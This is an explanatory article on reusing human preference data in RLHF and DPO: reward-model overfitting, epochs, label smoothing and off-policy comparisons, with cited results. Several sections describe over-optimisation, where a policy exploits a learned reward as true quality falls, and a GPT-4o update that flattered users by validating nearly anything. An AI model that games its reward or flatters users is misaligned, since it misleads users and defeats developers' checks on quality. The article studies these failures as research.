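# Reusing human preference data without teaching AI models the raters' quirks

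## How do human preferences become training data, and why are they scarce?

Human preference data records people's judgements about which of two answers from an AI system is better. Developers use it to tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but leaves it prone to ramble when someone asks a question. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on human preferences. This last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

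AI developers collect human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most requests. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they had people pick the best of several answers instead.

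These judgements are expensive, so developers reuse each one many times. A model may then learn more than they intended. Particular people made the choices under particular instructions, so the data reflects those people's habits as well as what makes an answer good. How often developers can reuse the data before a model learns those habits depends on how the training works.

### One comparison, from rater to model

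Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. Suppose a model writes two summaries, one that mentions the cycling and his nerves and one that mentions neither. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) reads the post and both summaries and picks the first. The post is the prompt. The prompt, the two summaries and the rater's choice make up one comparison, or preference pair.

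A choice about one post is no use for judging answers to other posts, so developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts human preference. They usually build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

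$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

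Suppose the reward model gives the first beach summary 1.2 and the second 0.4. The margin, the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer, is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the reward model predicts a 69% chance that a rater picks the first summary. The rater did, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had picked the second, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the push on the scores would have been more than twice as strong.

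Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have given the same result, because only the margin between them counts. Widening the margin from 0.8 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.05, and widening it further keeps lowering the loss slightly, though never to zero. The rater supplied one bit of information, and the formula treats a careful judgment and a misclick the same way. Some developers collect more information. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and Meta trained its reward models to put a wider margin between answers that differed clearly.

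The model that writes the answers is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. During tuning it answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no brake on it, this process can drive the policy towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

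Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, given the prompt, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

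Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form: take the starting model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale them so that they sum to one. Read backwards, the same formula gives the reward in terms of the policy. It equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and the loss applies directly to the policy (x stands for the prompt and y for an answer):

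$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.8 means that tuning has multiplied the probability of the chosen summary, relative to the rejected one, by e⁸, or about 3,000. Modest changes to each word's probability can produce a factor that large, because the probability of a whole summary is a product over dozens of words. The method, DPO for short, trains on stored comparisons and needs no new answers from the policy during training. It still learns a reward, which is implicit in the policy's probabilities, so it can learn the wrong reward just as a separate reward model can.

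### Quirks, overfitting and over-optimisation

A quirk is a pattern in the data that comes from particular raters or from how the data was collected, rather than from what makes answers better. Ziegler and colleagues encountered one when they trained models to write summaries. Their instructions told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying, but the tuned models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. One explanation they offer is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and 55 of the 60 copied summaries they checked were accurate. But accuracy alone does not explain why raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers also suspect that some raters checked mainly for copying because it let them work quickly.

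Training a model repeatedly on the same data can cause overfitting, where the model improves on the training examples but gets worse on unseen examples of the same kind. To avoid this, most developers stop training a reward model after one epoch, which is a full pass over the dataset. An overfitted reward model ranks the two beach summaries correctly because it has seen them before, but does worse on summaries of the next post. Developers can detect overfitting by holding back some comparisons from training and checking the model's accuracy on them.

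Over-optimisation happens one step later, when developers push a policy so far towards a learned reward that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Stiennon and colleagues tuned a range of policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light tuning improved the summaries. With more tuning, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions were the opposite of what raters preferred. The reward model stayed the same throughout, but the policy had moved to answers unlike any that raters had compared.

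In overfitting, Lambert explains, the training score and the held-out score diverge even though they measure the same task on different examples. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward is the wrong thing to measure. Held-out comparisons of the old kind can therefore look fine while the product gets worse. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The training metrics looked healthy and test users preferred the new version, but it would validate nearly anything a user told it, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

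The two failures make each other worse, because the policy can exploit every error in an overfitted reward model. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. The gap reflects what the first reward model had picked up from its own half of the data. The test would miss a quirk common to both halves, because it would raise both scores together.

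### Why human comparisons are scarce

Human preference data is scarce partly because it is expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Careful work also takes time. The 2020 summarisation data took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' time.

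Delivery is also slow. In *Preference Data*, the book's chapter on collection, Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with a smaller one costing about $500,000. That buys 500,000 comparisons at a dollar each, or 50,000 at ten dollars. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks calibrating, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. Vendors have a limited supply of suitable people, so anyone who wants comparisons on mathematics or code must book weeks ahead. The most useful comparisons are on-policy, meaning between answers written by the model now in training. Because that model keeps changing, a batch that arrives before the team can use it goes stale. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a finished model.

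Little of the human preference data that developers buy becomes public. Vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish it. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many newcomers skip human data and rely on AI labels or someone else's reward model.

The preference datasets whose sizes developers have disclosed vary enormously in size. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from *Llama 2*. The two most recent datasets come from a website, described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), where visitors vote between anonymous models.

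| Dataset | Date | Human comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries of Reddit posts | 2020 | 64,832 | Paid raters |
| Anthropic Helpful | 2022 | 122,387 | Paid raters |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2022 | 43,966 | Paid raters |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Paid raters |
| Chatbot Arena | January 2024 | about 240,000 | Over 90,000 website visitors |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | October 2026 | 6,858 | Website visitors |

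These counts can vary by source. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons for the OpenAI set, nearly three times its creators' figure, probably because the larger number includes comparisons collected for evaluation. Meta's in-house collection is more than eleven times the size of Anthropic Helpful and would cost at least $1.4 million at Lambert's 2026 prices.

The number in the last row is small because the task is harder. Each comparison is between two working websites that AI agents built from a user's request, and the researchers kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites out. They released 6,390 of the comparisons and believe this is the largest open collection of its kind. Judging results fairly takes more time as models take on longer jobs.

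### Four kinds of reuse

The simplest way to get more out of a comparison is to train on it again in a second or third epoch, but this carries the most direct risk of overfitting. Labels can also be reused without training any one model on the same label twice. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model twenty times over the course of a run, each time starting afresh and making one pass over all the labels collected so far, so the earliest labels were used in all twenty versions.

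Developers also reuse old comparisons for new models. The human judgments may still be sound, but they concern answers that the new model might never write. Meta collected fresh comparisons before each new round of Llama 2 because reward models quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of answers. It also kept older public datasets in the mix and saw no harm from them. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta trained its reward model on every comparison it had but used only the latest batches for DPO.

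A third kind of reuse, common but easily overlooked, is using a reward model to score far more answers than people labelled. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for two million training episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. The reward model therefore scored more than thirty answers for every label, and 400 for every label in the simplest tasks, which needed only 5,000 labels. Each score is an extrapolation from the labels, so a shortcut that raters took on some prompts can affect answers to prompts that no rater read. This kind of reuse risks over-optimisation, even if the reward model trained for a single epoch.

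Finally, human labels can guide AI labelling. A model produces most of the preference labels, and people supply examples, check the model's labels or decide difficult cases. Lambert cites work that found it best to send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to an AI system. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. A larger dataset tends to average out noise but not a consistent bias. The makers of the latest models have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI systems.

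## What happens when a model trains on the same comparisons more than once?

A second pass over the same comparisons gives a reward model no new information about what people prefer, but it can help if the model didn't learn everything it could from the first pass. It can also do harm, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing two scores apart even when the rater's choice was nearly random. In published results, one developer's reward models collapsed on a second epoch, while another group's improved.

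### Why repetition hardens chance labels

If 70% of raters would prefer one answer in a pair, the right margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because it predicts a 70% chance that a rater chooses that answer. With a hundred raters' choices on that pair, split 70 to 30, training would settle at that margin, because a larger one would increase the loss on the 30 dissenting choices by more than it reduced the loss on the other 70.

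Developers usually buy one label per pair, though. At a margin of m, the slope of the loss on that label is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\left[-\log \sigma(m)\right] = -(1 - \sigma(m))$$

The slope is negative for every m, so training keeps pushing the margin up, however wide it already is. The push weakens from 0.30 at a margin of 0.85 to 0.05 at a margin of 3, but each new epoch applies it again. In three cases out of ten, the single rater disagreed with the majority, so the push moves the scores in the wrong direction.

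The table shows how this affects the loss when the recorded label agrees with the majority. The third column is the average loss on the choice of a new rater from the same 70–30 population.

| Margin | Loss on the recorded label | Expected loss on a new rater's choice | Chance of matching a new rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 70% |
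| 6 | 0.002 | 1.80 | 70% |

At a margin of 3, the reward model has a higher expected loss than one that scores both answers equally. Its accuracy is unchanged because it still ranks the majority's answer first.

The first epoch avoids most of this problem because every comparison is new to the model. An update that lowers the loss on one comparison will, on average, also lower the loss on unseen comparisons, and the noise in one label is independent of the noise in the next. By the second epoch, the model's predictions have already moved towards each label. The model can now lower its loss by learning details that identify a particular pair, such as an unusual name, which don't help it with other pairs.

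Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, turned the argument about margins into a theorem. They replaced prompts and answers with a much simpler problem that has only three options, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Suppose raters compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Raters prefer option 1 to option 3 with probability σ(1), or 73%, so there is a 27% chance that the single label favours option 3. If it does, training to convergence places option 3 infinitely far above option 1, and a policy that maximises the learned reward picks option 3, whose true reward is 0.

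According to the theorem, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons there is a three-option problem of this kind in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained reward model's expected loss exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The case where the label points the wrong way is enough to give that probability. If each of the n comparisons has a 1-in-n chance of landing on the rare pair, the pair appears exactly once about 37% of the time. Its label points the wrong way in 27% of those cases, or about 10% of the time overall.

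The theorem shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Nearly every pair in real preference data is a rare pair, which is a reason for concern. However, nothing the three-option model learns about one option carries over to another, whereas a neural reward model uses the same parameters for every answer, so thousands of other comparisons also constrain the score it gives to any one answer.

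Zhu and colleagues also offer a reason why stopping early works. If all rewards start equal, a single update over the whole dataset sets each option's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, option 1 has about 731 wins and 269 losses against option 2, for a net score of 462, while option 3's net score can be at most 1. Option 1 therefore gets the higher reward regardless of the result of option 3's single comparison. Real training makes thousands of small updates per epoch, so this is more an analogy than a proof about epochs.

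### Letting the model soften its own labels

The drawback of stopping after one pass is that the scores may still be far from the truth even for pairs with plenty of data. The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, allows more passes but changes the labels along the way. Each label y starts at 1, meaning that the recorded winner won. After every epoch, the algorithm blends in the reward model's own prediction:

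$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,y_{\text{old}} + s\,\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In the next epoch the model trains towards the new label, so the best margin is now finite. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, s was 0.7. Suppose that after one epoch the model gives the majority's answer a 70% chance. If the rater agreed with the majority, the label drops from 1 to 0.79, and the best margin is 1.3. If the rater was in the minority, the model gives the recorded winner only a 30% chance. The label then drops to 0.51 and the best margin is almost zero, so one update has nearly erased the misleading label while keeping most of the sound one.

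The supporting theory relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When raters have compared a pair many times, the scores quickly settle near the true preference rate, before the labels have changed much. When they have compared it only once or twice, the label moves towards one half first, and the margin between the scores stays small. The guarantee holds only for a limited stretch of training, because the equations have a single resting point, with a margin of zero and a label of one half. A model that trained for long enough would therefore lose every preference it had learned. Labels also changed much faster in the experiments than the theorem assumes, and the researchers found that returning to the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) after each epoch helped.

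Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way on prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, the loss on unseen comparisons kept falling until it levelled off. Policies tuned against the ordinary reward models over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while those tuned against the smoothed ones kept improving.

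However, the labels in this test came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that served as the ground truth, with choices that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. These labels contain random noise but no rater quirks beyond those already in that model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting, and smoothing would probably do little to reduce that bias. If many raters prefer long answers, a reward model trained on their choices learns to predict that preference confidently, and the labels that express it stay close to 1.

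### Reward models that collapsed and reward models that improved

The rule of one epoch comes largely from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that its reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch. Their raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could contribute to as many as eight separate updates, and the model overfit even within one epoch. Counting only epochs can therefore miss a good deal of repetition. The researchers solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which greatly improved accuracy and loss on validation data.

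The starkest report comes from the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), on a language model for businesses, attributes to reward models a tendency towards heavy memorisation that causes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch". It gives no figures for the collapse. Cohere's answer was to train in two stages on different data:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
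| Comparisons | About 4 million, of lower quality | About 350,000, of high quality |
| Source of labels | An ensemble of reward models | Strength of human preference, ensembles, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Cohere trained for one epoch in the first stage and saved its best data for the end, when the updates were small. When an ensemble's label contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the comparison back to the first stage.

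Cohere also avoided labels of exactly 1. The most reliable comparisons had a target of 0.999, which caps the useful margin at about 6.9, and reliable ties had a target of 0.5. This prevents an unbounded margin more simply than iterative data smoothing does, because the labels don't have to be updated during training. Cohere did not report how much each part of its method contributed, so the soft labels may matter more or less than the order of the data.

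Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second epoch can help. They built a test in which a reward model usually has to give the one correct answer out of four the highest score, so that guessing would earn about 25%. They also trained 120 reward models of their own, some on about 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o had judged (the Tulu data) and some on 80,000 that the developers of the Skywork reward models had selected from existing datasets. These are the average scores from their trial of one, two and three epochs:

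| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Two one-epoch models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a gain of 0.3 could easily be luck. The rise from 60.0 to 63.5 and the steady fall at the highest learning rate are less likely to be luck. A third epoch never clearly beat a second, and Malik and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments.

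In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for five epochs to study how the models' predictions changed. They mention in passing that accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly. They trained the models they actually used for one or two epochs, stopping when accuracy stopped rising. Their three datasets were about 18,000 human-labelled comparisons of answers to general questions, 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 40,000 synthetic comparisons.

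### What might reconcile the results

The evidence is best for learning rate, because Malik and colleagues varied it while keeping the model and data the same. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, one epoch left the model undertrained, and a second brought its score to 60.1, about what one epoch reached at 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the first epoch had already moved the model too far. Part of the apparent benefit of repetition may therefore come from the weights moving further in total. Two epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ did beat every single-epoch run on the same model and data, but the researchers tried no rate between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, so one epoch at, say, 6 × 10⁻⁶ might have done as well.

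Cohere's first stage used a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the rate at which Malik's reward models deteriorated. A rate that high could explain the collapse on the second epoch, but Cohere used very large batches, which usually allow higher rates, and did not say which settings produced the collapse.

Singhal's reward models did not collapse after five passes over as few as 18,000 comparisons, while Cohere saw a collapse despite having millions available. This is surprising because a small dataset should be easier to memorise. One reason may be that Singhal's models had memorised very little, since most of their margins on the training comparisons stayed close to zero across the later epochs. The researchers also seem to have trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, instead of all the model's parameters, which would leave less room for memorising. New comparisons are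 still better than old ones. Malik and colleagues got worse results when they trained on only part of either dataset, and better ones when they combined the two.

The difference between these results may depend more on the amount of chance in the labels than on whether humans or an AI supplied them. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a second pass could reinforce many chance judgments, whereas GPT-4o probably judged Malik's comparisons more consistently. The labels in the test by Zhu and colleagues also came from a model, but with randomness built in, and ordinary training overfitted to them after one or two epochs. None of these groups compared human and AI labels over several epochs with everything else held equal.

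The groups also measured different things. The loss can rise steeply while accuracy stays flat, as happens between margins of 0.85 and 3 in the example above. Singhal and colleagues reported accuracy, so their reward models may well have become overconfident without this showing in the results. The difference in measures cannot fully explain the different findings, because accuracy did fall in Malik's runs at the highest learning rate.

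Whether overconfidence matters depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. In reinforcement learning, the size of the margin also matters, because training balances it against the KL penalty. Inflating a margin from 0.85 to 3 has the same effect on that pair as cutting the penalty to less than a third of its original size.

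Malik and colleagues compared a reward model trained for three epochs with one trained for a single epoch, both at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With best-of-16 sampling, the extra epochs lowered the average benchmark score from 51.5 to 48.0. Policies tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly differed, scoring 60.2 and 60.7. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which would hide any damage that an overfitted reward model did late in tuning.

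### Repeated passes with DPO

DPO uses the same loss, so repeated training also makes the model treat chance labels as firm preferences. The constant β slows this process but does not stop it, because at any value of β the loss on a single label keeps falling as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tracked DPO over several epochs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many language models, and measured how often the tuned model's answers beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test. For every starting model, the win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped significantly, so stopping after one epoch would have missed some of the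 improvement.

Barla and colleagues found that stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest picks a suboptimal checkpoint. That loss measures how a policy ranks stored answers, most of which other models wrote, while the win rate depends on the answers the policy itself produces, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the highest win rate. This is evidence against using the loss to decide when to stop, but not against stopping early. A developer can instead generate answers at each checkpoint and have them judged, at extra cost. Barla and colleagues themselves compared their method with its rivals at each method's best epoch.

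That method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains a LoRA adapter on each. Its practical version writes an answer by giving each candidate for the next word the lowest probability that any of the adapted models assigns to it, then rescaling the probabilities. An answer therefore needs a fairly high probability from every model, so a lucky label in only one part has little effect. With three parts for the Llama model and two for the others, win rates rose and then levelled off. At their best epochs, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, while the stronger of two rival methods won 70.7% and 82.8%.

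Splitting the data into too many parts leaves each adapter with too few comparisons to train on, and performance drops. PEPO also has to run several adapted models to produce each answer, and it does not yield a single model that a developer could train further. Neither PEPO nor Anthropic's split-data test would catch a quirk common to every part of the data.

### Why demonstrations tolerate more repetition

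Repetition looks far better in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written-out reasoning and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those updates covered. The Olmo3-7B model averaged 17.2% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 38.8% after 32 passes over 1,600. They had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, so if anything the comparison favoured fresh data.

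The gains levelled off once the model could predict almost every word of its training examples, even though its loss on unseen examples kept rising. But too much repetition hurt Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

Malik and colleagues kept the data the same and doubled the number of updates by adding a second epoch, which is a different test from holding the number of updates fixed. Kopiczko and colleagues also report results from training for more epochs on the same data. With 6,400 mathematical examples from a strong model, raising the number of epochs from one to four lifted the average from 10.6% to 24.1%, a much larger gain than any reward model made in Malik's trial.

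Some of the advantage is specific to long reasoning. The Olmo model finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. Much of what the model learned from repetition may have been how to finish its answers within the limit.

InstructGPT, however, shows a similar contrast on ordinary requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained its supervised model for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to worsen after the first, but further epochs improved both reward model scores and human ratings. The reward model in the same project overfit when trained for more than one epoch.

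Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that a demonstration contains thousands of words to predict, so a model that memorises it has at least memorised a way of answering. A comparison supplies only one bit, which a reward model can memorise through any detail that happens to distinguish the two answers.

Some errors also do more damage than others. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and it did about as well as one trained on correct reasoning, perhaps because most of the intermediate steps were still instructive or the problems were harder. Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped preferences in their training data, so that each flipped comparison taught the opposite preference, and one reward model scored 6.1, far below what guessing would score.

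If repetition causes trouble because each pair has only a one-bit label, collecting several raters' votes on each pair should make it safer. A 7–3 vote has a finite best margin, whereas training on a single label keeps pushing the margin higher. Testing this with ten votes per pair would require paying for each comparison ten times.

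## Can comparisons collected for an older model train a newer one?

Old comparisons can train a newer model, but they become less useful as the two models' answers diverge. If the new model would never write anything like the answers that raters compared, the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores the new model's answers.

Suppose an older model wrote answers of 50 to 300 words and the short ones tended to leave things out, so raters picked the longer answer 90% of the time. A reward model that only counted words would predict 90% of these labels correctly. Now suppose the new model's answers are all at least 600 words long and leave little out. The longer of two such answers is often just padded, and raters might pick it only 40% of the time. The word-counting reward model would then do worse than chance, and training the new model against it would make the answers even longer. Labelling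 another 100,000 pairs from the old model wouldn't help, because the longer answer would win most of those too.

### Why more labels of the old kind don't help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this argument into mathematical form. Let L_old(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons between the old model's answers, and L_new(θ) its average loss on comparisons between the new model's. With unlimited old comparisons, training finds the parameters θ_old that minimise L_old. Tuning the new model calls for the parameters θ_new that minimise L_new, and by definition

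$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \geq L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

Adding more old comparisons doesn't close this gap, because it only brings the reward model closer to θ_old. The gap would close if the reward model could match raters' preferences exactly on every kind of answer, but real reward models only approximate those preferences, and they do so best on the kinds of answers in their training data. Ackermann and colleagues considered a single training run, in which the policy gradually drifts away from the model that wrote the labelled answers, whereas with a new release the gap is there from the start.

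A larger reward model may extrapolate better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes tuning one policy against reward models of different sizes. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length stayed much more stable when it had 72 billion.

The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy might have produced:

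$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the chosen answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times. In the length example, the few old pairs in which both answers were long would get most of the weight. In a test on Reddit summaries, with a large reward model in place of human judges, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels.

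It is unclear how much of this gain came from the weights. The researchers also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone increased the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep a few comparisons from dominating the rest, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which would turn a weight of a million into about 1.01. The method also needs the probabilities the old model assigned to its answers, which developers rarely have for a borrowed dataset.

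*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers during tuning. This too sped up training and improved the final policy.

### Pooling comparisons over several rounds

Developers with enough money collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and tune the policy again. They then have to decide what to do with the comparisons from earlier rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the options in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters.

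In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the stand-in rater labelled them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model for five epochs on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on everything collected so far, or on a sample from all rounds no larger than the latest batch. They then tuned the policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations eight times with different random seeds.

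After one round, the policy's true score (the stand-in's own rating) turned negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those divergences with all three kinds of data. Pooling gave the highest true scores, mainly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the researchers tried.

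By the fourth round, though, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest batch, so its advantage doesn't show that old comparisons are as good as new ones. The sample of equal size is a fairer test. It did slightly better than the latest batch alone, so replacing some new comparisons with old ones did no harm in this experiment.

One reason may be that the researchers restarted the policy from the same starting model in every round of this test. As it trains, a restarted policy again produces the kinds of answers that earlier rounds covered, so the reward model still has to score them accurately. A new model built on a different base would not go through the same progression of answers. The stand-in rater also applied the same standard throughout, whereas a developer's raters and instructions may change between contracts.

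Restarting the policy each round was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, so further training had few distinct answers to choose between. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies gave steady improvement but did not match a full restart. However, restarting discards the tuning from the previous round.

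Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores from all rounds was no better than using the newest model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging came close to the results from pooled data.

### Borrowed answers and a model's own answers in DPO

DPO learns only from stored answers, so it matters a good deal where they came from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if the model being trained, or a recent checkpoint of it, wrote them. Lambert extends the term to the whole family of models, and adds that the need for such data is not well documented. Other pairs are off-policy, and most experiments use off-policy pairs from unrelated models. These experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about pairs from a model's own predecessor.

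In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models on pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and, separately, on pairs each model wrote itself. The same preference model labelled both sets, so only the answers differed. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and the last column shows how often the labelling model preferred the untuned model's answers to UltraFeedback's.

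| Model | Before DPO | After borrowed pairs | After own pairs | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
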